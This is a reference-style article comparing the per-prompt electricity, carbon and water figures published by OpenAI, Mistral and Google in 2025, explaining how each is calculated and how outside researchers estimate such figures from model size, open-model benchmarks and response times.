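# Per-prompt energy, carbon and water figures published by AI developers, and the disputes over how they are calculated

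## The published figures and what they are made of

A per-prompt figure is the electricity, carbon emissions or water that a developer attributes to one prompt (or query), meaning one request to an AI model and the answer it produces. Between June and August 2025, three developers published such figures: OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT; Mistral AI, a French company whose assistant is Le Chat; and Google, which runs Gemini. Until then, public debate had relied largely on calculations by outsiders, the best known of which put a ChatGPT query at about 3 watt-hours (Wh). A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, and 1,000 Wh equal one kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit used on household electricity bills.

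### The three disclosures

OpenAI's disclosure was the first and the shortest. On 10 June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, a post on his personal blog, that "the average query" uses about 0.34 Wh of electricity and about 0.000085 gallons of water, which is 0.32 millilitres (mL). He compared the electricity to running an oven for a little over a second or an efficient light bulb for a couple of minutes, but he did not explain his method and gave no carbon figure. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed a real number to compare with outside estimates, but noted that Altman did not say which machines the figure covers or whether the average spans several ChatGPT models or only one. BGR's *How Much Energy Does Each ChatGPT Prompt Really Use?* also raised the question of which models were included.

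Six weeks later, on 22 July, Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) presented the results of a life-cycle assessment, which counts a product's environmental impacts from raw materials to disposal. Mistral carried it out with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, the French ecological transition agency. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it. The assessment gives impacts per answer of 400 tokens, or roughly 300 English words. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one.

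For one such answer, Mistral reported 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (gCO₂e), 45 mL of water and 0.16 milligrams of antimony equivalent. Carbon dioxide equivalent counts all greenhouse gases, converted to the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Antimony equivalent measures the depletion of metals and minerals, weighting each by its scarcity relative to antimony. At the rate Mistral quotes for gold, 0.16 milligrams corresponds to extracting about 0.07 milligrams of gold. The announcement contains no electricity figure. Mistral calls the study a first approximation, partly because nobody has yet compiled a reliable inventory of what goes into making the chips.

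Google followed in August with a technical paper, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It reported that the median text prompt in the Gemini Apps in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh, caused 0.03 gCO₂e and consumed 0.26 mL of water. The median prompt is the one in the middle when prompts are ranked by energy use. Google was the only one of the three to publish its formulas, a breakdown of electricity use by type of equipment and a list of what it left out. Outsiders can check Google's reasoning but not its measurements, which come from internal monitoring.

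| Company | Date | Unit | What it reported | Method published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 2025 | "Average" ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh; 0.000085 gallons (0.32 mL) of water | No |
| Mistral | July 2025 | 400-token answer from Le Chat | 1.14 gCO₂e; 45 mL of water; 0.16 mg antimony equivalent | In part: standards, reviewers and scope, but no electricity use |
| Google | August 2025 | Median Gemini Apps text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 Wh; 0.03 gCO₂e; 0.26 mL of water | Yes, with formulas and exclusions |

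Water is the only quantity that all three companies reported. The two electricity figures are close, with OpenAI's about 1.4 times Google's, but this is weak evidence that either is right. OpenAI's figure is an average while Google's is a median, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Altman's number includes the same equipment as Google's.

### From a prompt to an answer

A developer trains a model by running very large amounts of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions are good. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. A developer trains a model once, but inference happens with every prompt. Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* reports that researchers expect inference to account for most of a model's emissions over time. Google's and Mistral's per-prompt figures cover inference. Google leaves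 out training, Mistral reports it separately, and Altman did not mention it.

A prompt travels over the internet to the provider's network, which passes it to a machine in a data centre. Software splits the text into tokens. The machine contains one or more accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, and a host computer whose ordinary processor and memory keep them supplied with work. The accelerators first process all the tokens of the request together (prefill), then generate the answer token by token (decoding). In the basic procedure, each new token takes another pass through the model, although the machine stores intermediate results to avoid recomputing everything that came before. A prompt's footprint therefore depends heavily on the length of the answer, which is why Mistral had to fix a length before it could state a figure. Google's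 service also uses supporting models, for instance to classify a request or help route it to the right model.

The accelerators use only part of the electricity. The host computer also draws power, as do the machines a provider keeps on in case traffic surges or other machines fail. Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat, and the cooling equipment that removes it also uses electricity. Many data centres also evaporate water for cooling, and this is the water that Google counts.

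The energy of a single prompt cannot be metered directly, because the chips process many users' requests together, known as batching, and the standby machines and cooling plant serve all of those users. A company therefore has to divide the electricity that a group of machines used over some period by the number of prompts they answered. Elsworth and colleagues did this for each model behind the Gemini Apps, over a day or longer. Every per-prompt figure based on operating data is calculated this way, so it can change with either the electricity used or the number of prompts. A half-idle machine, for example, uses more electricity per prompt than a busy one, even if the model and the question are identical.

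### The general formula

Carbon and water follow from the electricity. In general form, the calculation is:

- energy per prompt = electricity used by the equipment counted ÷ number of prompts
- carbon per prompt = energy per prompt × carbon factor + any share of manufacture and training
- water per prompt = energy per prompt × water factor + any share of manufacture and training

The carbon factor is the amount of greenhouse gas a company assigns to each kilowatt-hour, and the water factor is the number of litres of water it assigns. Both depend on where the data centre is and what the company decides to count.

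Google's paper gives enough numbers to recalculate its carbon and water figures. Its carbon factor was 94 grams per kWh, which credits the company for the clean electricity it buys. Multiplying this by 0.24 Wh gives 0.023 grams. Google then added about 0.010 grams for emissions other than those from purchased electricity, chiefly from manufacturing the accelerators and their host computers, and nothing for training. The total is 0.033 grams, which Google rounded to 0.03. For water, it applied a factor of 1.15 litres per kWh to 0.22 Wh, because the factor is defined by the electricity the computers use, excluding the cooling and power equipment around them. The result is 0.25 mL, and rounding in the inputs can explain the difference from the published 0.26 mL.

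The carbon factor alone can change the emissions figure for a request about eightfold. *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026), from the smaller company Berget AI, reported that a typical request to Kimi K3, an open model, emits about 0.4 grams of carbon dioxide in Sweden, 2.5 in Germany and 3.2 in Texas. The hardware was identical in each place, so the differences come only from how the electricity is generated.

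Altman disclosed only electricity and water figures. Dividing the water figure by the electricity figure gives about 0.95 litres per kWh, close to the 1.1 from Google's figures. OpenAI may therefore have counted, as Google did, little more than cooling water at the data centre, though Altman did not say so.

Mistral, by contrast, published carbon and water figures but not the electricity use behind them. Readers cannot calculate that electricity use from the carbon figure without knowing the carbon factor and the share of emissions that came from manufacturing. If all 1.14 grams had come from electricity, the answer would have taken 12 Wh at Google's factor of 94 grams per kWh, or 3.3 Wh at 345 grams, the average for the grids that supply Google's data centres before any credit for clean-energy purchases. Any share for manufacturing would lower both estimates. The published data therefore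 do not allow a comparison of the energy efficiency of Le Chat and Gemini, although the two companies' figures often appear side by side.

The published results still differ widely. Mistral's carbon figure is 38 times Google's (1.14 against 0.03 grams, or about 35 times using Google's unrounded 0.033). Its water figure is about 170 times Google's and 140 times OpenAI's. These ratios don't rank the companies' machines, because the companies calculated their figures differently. Mistral used the local grid's average emissions, while Google used a factor adjusted for its energy purchases. Mistral also counted the upstream impacts of its equipment and electricity more fully. Its figures are for a 400-token answer, while Google's are for its median prompt. Mistral also wrote that its computing often took place in regions with carbon-intensive electricity and sometimes with scarce water, so part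 of the gap may well reflect real differences in emissions and water use. The following sections examine how much each of these differences contributes.

### Newer figures, and companies that have published none

As of early December 2026, none of the three companies appears to have replaced its 2025 figure. OpenAI has come closest. Its educational web page *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), last updated on 9 June 2026, gives about 0.3 Wh for a typical query. OpenAI took this figure from an outside estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI for an earlier model, GPT-4o, rather than from its own measurements. The page does not mention Altman's 0.34 Wh, and it describes the company's own energy benchmarks for models like GPT-4 as not yet published.

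Altman's figure also predates the release of GPT-5 and its later upgrades, as Fortune (2026) pointed out in February. According to BGR, outside laboratories estimated that GPT-5 might use up to 8.6 times as much power per query as GPT-4. OpenAI has neither confirmed nor corrected that estimate.

Mistral promised in 2025 to keep its environmental reports up to date. Its figures describe Mistral Large 2. In October 2026, Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* announced a model with a trillion parameters, the company's largest so far, which it trained and first offered to the public from its own data centres in Europe. The company does not seem to have published a new footprint per answer with it. The Mistral Large 2 figures are a poor guide to the new model because Mistral's own study found that impacts grow roughly in proportion to model size, and because the change of data centre may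 also have altered the carbon and water factors.

Google's May 2025 values still circulate. In mid-November 2026, *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) still gave five drops of water (0.26 mL) as the company's figure. A few weeks earlier, *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) put an ordinary chatbot answer at about a third of a watt-hour, based on figures from Altman, Google and Epoch AI. All three date from 2025, so anyone who quotes them at the end of 2026 is describing the models and user habits of a year and a half earlier.

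Most other large developers have published no per-query figures. In March 2026 the environmental website Earth911 found none from Anthropic, Perplexity, Apple, xAI (for its chatbot Grok) or Microsoft (for Copilot). Anthropic, which makes Claude, had also not reported its company-wide emissions in any public filing, and pointed instead to the renewable-energy commitments of the cloud companies whose data centres it uses. In November, Worland (2026) wrote in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO* that the company was relying on gas for its upcoming data centres and not talking much about the climate implications.

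*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper on how companies should account for the AI services they buy, suggests that providers withhold figures for commercial reasons. The figures outsiders most want, such as a particular model's energy per request, the batch sizes and how busy the hardware is, overlap with information that providers have good reason to keep from competitors. Yet secrecy may work against providers, since outside tests tend to miss the savings from running at full scale and so overstate the footprint. Berget AI, a small Swedish provider that runs open models, has less to keep secret, and since October 2026 its customers have been able to see the estimated emissions of each request.

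## Which equipment is counted

A company that calculates electricity use per prompt must first decide which electricity to count. The list of equipment and activities it counts is the measurement boundary.

### Google's calculation

Elsworth and colleagues first identify every language model that serves the Gemini Apps, including the supporting models for scoring, ranking and routing. They then use Google's internal records to trace each model to the computing jobs that run it, and each job to particular machines. Each machine consists of a host tray and one or more trays of accelerators.

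Google measures each tray's power at the power supply, so the reading includes components other than the chips, such as the links between accelerators in the same machine. Google also tracks how long each machine is assigned to a model and how much of that time it is idle.

The remaining input is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity its computers use. At a PUE of 1.09, every kilowatt-hour of computing brings with it another 0.09 kWh for cooling, power conversion and the other needs of the building. The formulas, in plain symbols, are:

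- total energy = sum over all machines and hours of (machine power × assigned time × PUE)
- overhead energy = sum over all machines and hours of (machine power × assigned time × (PUE − 1))
- idle energy = sum over all machines and hours of (idle power × idle time)
- active energy = total energy − overhead energy − idle energy
- accelerator energy = active energy × accelerator power ÷ machine power
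- processor and memory energy = active energy × host power ÷ machine power
- energy per prompt = total energy, or any one component, ÷ number of prompts

Machine power is host power plus accelerator power, averaged over the hour. In a hypothetical example, a machine that averages 1,000 watts for an hour uses 1,000 Wh, and a PUE of 1.09 adds 90 Wh of overhead, for a total of 1,090 Wh. If the machine was idle for six minutes at 400 watts, 40 Wh of its 1,000 Wh is idle energy and 960 Wh is active energy. If the accelerators used 70% of the active energy, they used 672 Wh and the host used 288 Wh. At 4,500 prompts in that hour, the total including overhead is 0.24 Wh per prompt.

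The measuring period is long enough that prompts in progress at its start or end make no noticeable difference. The division gives one average per model, and the published figure is the average for the model that serves the median prompt. The paper does not explain how Google adds the energy of, say, a routing model to that of the model that writes the answer.

### Where the 0.24 watt-hours go

Google published two sets of component figures, one for its whole fleet and one for the tenth of its data centres that use the least energy per prompt.

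| Component, Wh per median text prompt | Whole fleet | Most efficient tenth of data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Active processors and memory | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Data-centre overhead | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Across the fleet, active accelerators use 58% of the energy, and the processors and memory beside them use another quarter. The full figure is about 1.7 times what the active accelerators use alone.

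The overhead is small because Google's data centres are unusually efficient. Their average PUE was 1.09 when the paper appeared, and Clubic's *+37%, malgré ses efforts, la consommation de électrique de Google explose* (2026) gave the same value in its coverage of Google's 2026 environmental report. Epoch AI cites higher American averages for 2023, at 1.14 for specialised AI data centres and 1.43 for data centres in general. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, an independent tool for estimating the footprint of commercial models, uses 1.45 by default. Google's machines use 0.22 Wh per median prompt before overhead, so the same computing would take 0.25 Wh at a PUE of 1.14 and 0.32 Wh at 1.45.

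PUE also varies over time. In *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures*, Pasianotto, Cozzini and Tosato (2026) monitored a research data centre in Trieste for 28 days and found that its PUE ranged from 1.25 to 1.60, rising and falling with the outdoor temperature. The same job there could use over a quarter more electricity at one hour than at another. Google's PUE of 1.09 has much less room to vary, so using an annual average is unlikely to introduce much error.

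Google's count of idle capacity covers the standby accelerators and host trays that it has set aside for the model and product in question, including during pauses while machines switch from one workload to another. The formulas would exclude a machine that is powered on but not assigned to any model.

Few other estimates count idle machines. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compiles published estimates of the energy AI uses per task in a database. Of the 132 estimates with an energy value, 127 count accelerators, 112 count the host and 94 fully count overhead, but only one fully counts idle capacity. A single modelling study supplies 91 of the database's 134 entries, so these proportions partly reflect one team's choices. Leaving out idle machines would lower Google's figure by only about a tenth.

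The 0.02 Wh for idle machines understates the energy Google wastes by having more capacity than it needs at a given moment. A machine that is answering three requests when it could handle thirty counts as active, so the extra electricity it uses per request is included in the accelerator figure.

### The narrower figure of 0.10 watt-hours

The paper also gives a lower result for the median prompt, 0.10 Wh, from what it calls the "existing approach". Google designed this calculation to resemble earlier studies, and it departs from the main method in two ways at once. It counts only the active accelerators, and it uses only the most efficient tenth of data centres, to imitate a benchmark on heavily loaded chips. (Some real benchmarks do the reverse and run without batching, which raises their results.)

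The choice of equipment explains only part of the 2.4-fold gap between 0.10 and 0.24 Wh, which Google presents as a reason to standardise what companies count. Across the whole fleet, counting the full list instead of accelerators alone raises the figure from 0.14 to 0.24 Wh, or 1.7 times. The other factor of 1.4 comes from the choice of data centres, since the figure for the efficient tenth would be only 0.17 Wh with every component included. Bahi also got 0.17 Wh, by multiplying 0.10 by Google's ratio of 1.72, and attributed the remaining gap to the sampling of busier machines in more efficient data centres.

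The technical paper mentions both causes. Google's public announcement, *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025), mentions only the first, describing 0.10 Wh as the result of counting only active chips. Someone who read only the announcement would overestimate how much the boundary matters. Busier machines may not explain the whole factor of 1.4. Google selected the data centres by their results, so newer chips or a lighter mix of models could also have put a site among the best tenth.

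The paper gives inconsistent carbon and water values for this narrower figure: 0.01 gCO₂e and 0.15 mL in the text, but 0.02 gCO₂e and 0.12 mL in the results table. Vahdat and Dean repeat the table's values, which fit the formulas better. At 1.15 litres per kWh, 0.10 Wh corresponds to 0.115 mL of water. At 94 grams per kWh, it corresponds to 0.009 grams of carbon dioxide, and the table's allowance of 0.007 grams for emissions other than purchased electricity brings the total to 0.016 grams. The 0.01 in the text may cover electricity alone, but the 0.15 mL has no obvious derivation. The inconsistency does not affect the headline figures for the full boundary.

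### How far accelerator readings fall short elsewhere

According to *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), by Oviedo and colleagues, some studies count only GPU power, while others include CPUs or further overhead. Analysts who start from a GPU reading need a multiplier to estimate the power used by the whole facility, and Google's data suggest 1.7. Elsworth and colleagues contrast this with the doubling that MIT Technology Review had applied to benchmark results. Epoch AI, working from the specifications of an Nvidia server, multiplies chip power by 1.82 to account for other components, including network switches and storage. Multiplying again by a PUE of 1.14 gives an overall multiplier of about 2.1.

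Measurements in Trieste were higher still. Pasianotto and colleagues ran three open models on a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, with 20 simulated users sending prompts for 15 minutes at a time. They compared the energy used by the working GPUs with that used by the whole server, multiplied by the PUE at that moment. This total was 2.4 to 4.6 times the GPU reading. Fans, memory, the motherboard, drives and the switches between GPUs used roughly a third or more of the server's energy.

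These multiples can't be used to correct Google's figures. The 4.6 comes from a model that used two of the eight GPUs but whose total included the power drawn by the six idle ones. When a model used all eight, the multiple fell to about 2.4 or 2.5, and the building's PUE of 1.35 to 1.41 explains a good part of that. Google's accelerator figure also already includes some of what the Trieste team counted under other components, such as the links between chips. The experiment does show that a chip's own power counter is a poor guide to the total electricity use of a small installation.

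In the same data, a change of boundary can reverse a comparison between models. Per 1,000 tokens, the GPU counters recorded 0.26 Wh for Llama-4-Scout on two GPUs and 0.42 Wh for GPT-OSS-120B on eight. For the whole facility, Llama-4-Scout used more, at 1.20 Wh against 1.07 Wh. This was mainly because its total included the energy used by six idle GPUs, which a better-organised service might have given other work. The reversal supports Google's case for a broad boundary, because an engineer who measured only the GPUs would have picked the set-up with the higher total.

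### What stays outside

Google does not count the external networks that carry a prompt to its data centres, the networks inside those data centres, users' devices, data storage, or training. It defers training to future work and gives no separate reason for excluding storage.

The paper leaves out internal networks on the grounds that they use negligible energy for a text prompt. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, pointed out that Google published no upper limit on that energy to support the claim. The Decoder, a technology news site, accepted that the omission may be minor for simple text but argued that complex jobs strain the networks linking thousands of chips.

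*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) gives a figure for network energy, which Google describes only in words. Its model of AI use at Australian universities multiplies the energy of the working servers by 1.31, a factor taken from Oviedo and colleagues. The factor combines 8% for demand that varies through the day, 10% for spare capacity and 10% for the network (1.08 × 1.10 × 1.10). The network allowance draws on Nvidia's power specifications for a large reference system, and the other two are illustrative assumptions, so none of the three was measured on a commercial service. If the network allowance held for Google, the energy of its median prompt would rise from 0.24 to 0.26 Wh.

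Both positions can be reasonable, because they may refer to different quantities. A prompt and its answer amount to a few kilobytes of text, and sending them through switches that are already running takes almost no additional electricity. But the switches draw power all day so that prompts can pass through them, and each prompt's share of that power could be several per cent of its total energy use. Google does not say which of the two it estimated. It divides the energy used by idle machines among the prompts, so treating the network the same way would be more consistent.

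Some serving methods also send far more than text across the data-centre network. Google's paper lists running prefill and decoding on separate accelerators among common efficiency techniques. When those accelerators are in different machines, the intermediate results have to cross the network, and they are much larger than the text they represent.

Storage also uses energy when idle. In Trieste, 23 storage servers drew about 9.2 kilowatts when idle and only about 9.65 under a heavy test load, so Pasianotto and colleagues concluded that most of the energy used by storage goes to keeping it switched on. The amount of storage a chatbot needs per prompt is unknown, and nobody can say how much energy Gemini's figure leaves out by excluding it.

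### Whether control is the right test

Google says it counts significant uses of energy under its operational control, which it defines as "the ability to implement changes to behavior". For this reason, it excludes external networks and users' devices.

Three practical arguments support the rule. Google has no meters on a mobile operator's masts or a customer's phone, so including them would add guesses to a figure whose main strength is that it is based on measurement. The operator and the customer already pay for that electricity, and it would be counted twice if each party added it to its own total. A figure limited to what Google can change is also one its engineers can work to reduce.

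Yet control over equipment determines who could reduce its electricity use, but a person who asks how much electricity a prompt uses wants the total. A user's laptop drawing 15 watts uses 0.25 Wh in a minute, slightly more than the median Gemini prompt uses in the data centre. How much of that electricity should be attributed to the prompt is debatable, since the laptop would often have been on anyway.

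Google does not consistently follow its own rule of counting only what it controls. It leaves out its internal networks, its storage and the training of its models, although it controls all three. Its carbon calculation also includes emissions from manufacturing chips and servers, most of which occur in other companies' factories. Lack of control therefore explains only two of the five exclusions, neither of which is among the larger ones.

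The rule is least useful for comparing companies. A developer that moved its machines into a contractor's building could drop the cooling from its figure without saving any electricity. Mytton asked whether Google's Gemini figure includes facilities that other companies operate, and how efficient they are. Google's London cloud region runs in one such facility, which is missing from Google's published list of data centres. For companies like Anthropic, which rent their computing from cloud providers, a strict test of control could exclude most of the building.

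Leaving out phones and home networks seems defensible if the company discloses it, and Google is not alone in doing so. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes a boundary for corporate accounts that lists host systems, idle and reserved capacity, overhead, hardware manufacture and training, but not external networks or users' devices. Leaving out equipment inside the data centre seems less defensible, because a prompt depends on it regardless of who holds the lease, and the provider can at least ask the landlord for a reading.

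### What OpenAI and Google have not disclosed

None of this can be done for OpenAI's 0.34 Wh figure, because Altman did not say which equipment it includes. Bahi records the figure's boundary as unknown and leaves the value unadjusted.

Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh needs no adjustment if it already includes hosts, idle machines and cooling. If it covers only accelerators, multiplying it by Google's ratio of 1.72 gives 0.58 Wh, while applying Epoch AI's allowances for Nvidia servers gives about 0.7 Wh, nearly three times Google's figure.

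Google's disclosure also leaves out the names of the models, the number of tokens in a typical prompt and answer, the mix of TPUs and GPUs, and the number of prompts. Nobody can tell without the model names how much of the traffic went to small models that use little energy, and The Decoder could not establish whether the figure covers models that generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. The missing token counts prevent conversion of the result into energy per token, the unit in which most benchmarks of open models are easiest to compare. The hardware mix would help to show how much of the efficiency comes from Google's chips and how much from its software. The number of prompts is needed to estimate the Gemini Apps' total electricity use from the 0.24 Wh figure.

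Vahdat and Dean state in a footnote that no independent third party has verified the data. Outsiders cannot easily test it themselves. Sustainable AI Group estimates the energy of closed models by measuring open ones on similar hardware, but it found no accessible tool that measures energy directly on Google's TPUs. Its estimate for Gemini therefore starts from the accelerator energy that Google published and is not an independent check on that number.

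## Estimates made from outside the companies

Outsiders do not know how much electricity a company's machines used or how many prompts they answered. Researchers have therefore calculated the energy per prompt from the size of the model and the speed of the chips, measured it by running open models on machines they control, or estimated it from how long a closed service took to respond. All of these methods use assumptions in place of the missing data. For short text prompts, the results range from a few hundredths of a watt-hour to more than 20 watt-hours, depending on the model and the method.

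### Calculation from model size and chip speed

Alex de Vries estimated in a 2023 article in *Joule* that a ChatGPT query uses about 3 Wh. The estimate spread as the claim that a query uses ten times the energy of a Google search, but that comparison relied on a search figure of 0.3 Wh that Google had published in 2009. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) blames this kind of problem on missing company data, because people want figures and use weak ones when they have nothing better.

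In February 2025 Epoch AI redid the calculation for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, and arrived at 0.3 Wh. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token it generates. ("Active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token.) OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size, so Epoch AI assumed 400 billion parameters, a quarter of them active. The rest of the calculation is short:

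- operations = 2 × 100 billion active parameters × 500 tokens = 100 trillion
- chip time = 100 trillion ÷ (989 trillion per second × 10%) = about 1 second
- energy = 1 second × 1,500 watts × 70% ÷ 3,600 = about 0.29 Wh

The 989 trillion is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, and the 1,500 watts is the chip's maximum power plus its share of the power used by the server and the building. The least certain input is the assumption that chips run at 10% of peak speed. Chips run far below their peak when they generate text because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI checked the assumption against prices. At full speed, a rented H100 could generate a million tokens of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, for about 22 cents, while providers charged $3.50 on average. If chip rental is their main cost and profits are small, the chips run at roughly 6% of peak.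 Larger profits would mean a higher percentage and less energy per answer.

De Vries started from an estimate of ChatGPT's computing costs by the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to Epoch AI, the SemiAnalysis estimate assumed 175 billion parameters, older A100 chips, and 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output per query. De Vries then assumed that the servers ran at maximum power, or 800 watts per GPU. Compared with Epoch AI's own estimate, the answer was four times as long and the model had 1.75 times the active parameters, which together account for a factor of seven. That leaves a factor of about 1.4 for all other differences, including the chips, their power and how heavily they were used, some of which partly cancel out.

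The assumed length of the answer explains more of the gap between the estimates than anything else. Epoch AI's newer assumption of 500 tokens is clearly better than the older one of 2,000, which is about 1,500 words. The average response in a large dataset of chatbot conversations had roughly 260 tokens. Epoch AI chose 500 to err on the high side, and its method would give about 0.15 Wh at 260 tokens.

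With other plausible assumptions, the result falls to 0.1 Wh or rises to between 1 and 4 Wh, a range that still includes de Vries's figure. Longer prompts also raise the estimate, which Epoch AI put at about 2.5 Wh for a query with 10,000 tokens of input and almost 40 Wh for one with 100,000. The calculation shows how much each assumption affects the result, but not which assumptions are true of ChatGPT.

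Model size is only a rough guide to energy use. In *From Prompts to Power*, Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas (2025) made more than 32,500 energy measurements on 155 models, many of them variants they had altered to isolate one design feature. Parameter count explained only about half of the variation in energy use. Two small models of nearly equal size, OPT-2.7B and Gemma-2B, differed more than twofold in energy use on the same chip with the same number of tokens.

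### Measurement of open models

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model and measure the power it draws. This removes the need to guess the model's size, but the result depends heavily on how many requests the tester sends at once.

Hugging Face's *AI Energy Score* rates models' energy use from one to five stars, under fixed test conditions that make the ratings comparable. For text generation, each model answers 1,000 queries on Nvidia H100 GPUs, with a batch size of one, meaning one query at a time. The test is run ten times, and the score counts only GPU energy. Hugging Face chose a batch size of one for comparability, but acknowledges that commercial services often use larger batches to make better use of their hardware.

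ML.ENERGY, a university benchmark project, tests models while they serve many requests at once. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, by Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft, compares its results with AI Energy Score's for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. AI Energy Score's average was 1.72 Wh per query, 43 times ML.ENERGY's median of 0.04 Wh. Both tests used H100 GPUs and stored each parameter in 16 bits.

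Oviedo and colleagues reduce the higher figure to 1.01 Wh to reflect the 8-bit format common in commercial services. They leave the lower figure unchanged because they assume that four GPUs at 16 bits are equivalent to eight at 8 bits. This narrows the gap to a factor of 25, but the unadjusted comparison is more even-handed.

Batching can produce a gap of this size. The chips must read the model's active parameters from memory to generate each token, and requests processed together can share much of that reading. Caravaca and colleagues measured the effect on Llama 3.1 405B, using 16 A100 GPUs and prompts with 300 tokens of input and 300 of output. One prompt alone took 15.4 seconds and used 21.7 Wh of GPU energy. A hundred prompts together took 29.4 seconds and used 60.4 Wh, or about 0.6 Wh each.

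Energy per prompt fell by a factor of 36 on identical hardware because the machines produced a hundred times as much text, while average power (energy divided by time) rose by less than half and running time nearly doubled. Caravaca and colleagues expect real services to run below their largest possible batch size because every request in progress, especially a long one, takes up memory, and users won't wait long for an answer.

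Even a measurement on live traffic can be misleading if the traffic is light. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) recorded about 4 Wh per query for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, while it answered real requests. According to Epoch AI, that service had few users and did not batch their requests. This makes the figure a poor guide to ChatGPT's energy use, although it was accurate for BLOOM's server.

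AI Energy Score's results have the same limitation. They are useful for ranking models under equal conditions, but multiplying them by the number of ChatGPT users would greatly overestimate the service's energy use. The batched figures underestimate a whole service's energy use because they cover only GPUs. Multiplying by about 2.1, Epoch AI's combined allowance for the rest of the server and the building, would raise ML.ENERGY's figure from 0.04 Wh to about 0.08 Wh.

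### Inference from a service's speed

Nobody outside OpenAI can load GPT-4o onto a test machine, but anyone can time its answers. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, used published speed tests of 30 models, taken through the interfaces that companies offer to programmers (APIs). They multiplied the duration of a request by the power they attributed to it:

- energy per query = (output tokens ÷ tokens per second + time to first token) ÷ 3,600 × watts per request × PUE

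To estimate the power used per request for a large model such as GPT-4o, the team assumed a server with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, running at about half its maximum power and handling eight requests at once. This gives roughly 0.7 kilowatts per request, including the building's overhead.

A short GPT-4o query, with 100 tokens of input and 300 of output, used an estimated 0.42 Wh. A long one, with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output, used 1.79 Wh. The same long prompt used an estimated 39 Wh on OpenAI's o3 and 34 Wh on DeepSeek-R1, both of which reason at length before answering, but only 0.45 Wh on the small GPT-4.1 nano.

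The batch size of eight strongly affects these results. Jegham and colleagues chose it because most services return the first token quickly, which is consistent with batches of 4 to 16. If the speed stayed the same, processing 16 requests at once would halve the GPT-4o figure to 0.21 Wh, and processing four would double it to 0.84 Wh.

A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes a slower answer uses more energy. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size, and the team assigned them the same hardware, yet it estimated 1.10 Wh for a short prompt to the older model and 0.25 Wh for the newer. Only the speed input could produce that difference. Some of the difference may reflect better serving software, but a provider can also slow each answer by processing more requests at once, which saves energy. In the test by Caravaca and colleagues, each prompt took nearly twice as long in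 a batch of a hundred but used 97% less energy. A formula with a fixed batch size would have nearly doubled the energy estimate.

Jegham and colleagues also used speed to infer which hardware each model ran on. GPT-4o mini is smaller than GPT-4o but answered more slowly, so they concluded that OpenAI ran it on older A100 chips. On that assumption, the small model used as much energy as the large one for short prompts and slightly more for long ones. They supported the conclusion with a statistical comparison against Microsoft's faster version of the same model. The test shows that the calculated energies differ, but OpenAI's version could have been slower because its chips were older or because they were handling more requests at once.

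Later studies tie the timing to measurements. Mistral offers some of its models both as downloads and through its API, so *This Is Taking Too Long* (2026) could compare the API's response times with those of the same models on local machines. From this comparison, it inferred which GPU set-up Mistral was using.

Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, extended the idea to inputs of up to 200,000 tokens. They ran Mistral-Small-2603 on three arrangements of H100 and H200 GPUs, with batches of 1 to 16, and fitted an equation for time and another for energy to each arrangement. To estimate an API's energy use, they find the local arrangement with the most similar timing and use its energy equation. They argue that time alone is not enough to estimate energy when the hardware and its power draw are hidden. They also criticise earlier estimators for treating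 the input's contribution as negligible, because they found that time and energy grow with both the length of the input and the square of that length.

This method improves on assumed power figures, but it can only match a service to one of the set-ups on the list. A commercial provider with bigger batches or different chips might have the same response time but use a different amount of electricity.

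The broadest attempt so far is CLEER, which Sustainable AI Group launched in September 2026 and which underlies the dashboard mentioned earlier. The group ran more than 2,400 tests on over 20 open models, from 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, varying the hardware, the batching and how the work was split between chips. It then matched each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it and estimated its energy per token from their measured power curves. CLEER draws on tests at many batch sizes, whereas Jegham and colleagues fixed one batch size for every model.

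Sustainable AI Group's estimates differ more than thirtyfold between models given the same task. The most capable tier of each company's models used nearly four times as much energy on average as the lightweight tier. In about one in five comparisons, the cheaper model had the higher estimate. The group gives every model the same number of tokens, so its ranking leaves out the extra energy used by models that tend to write at length.

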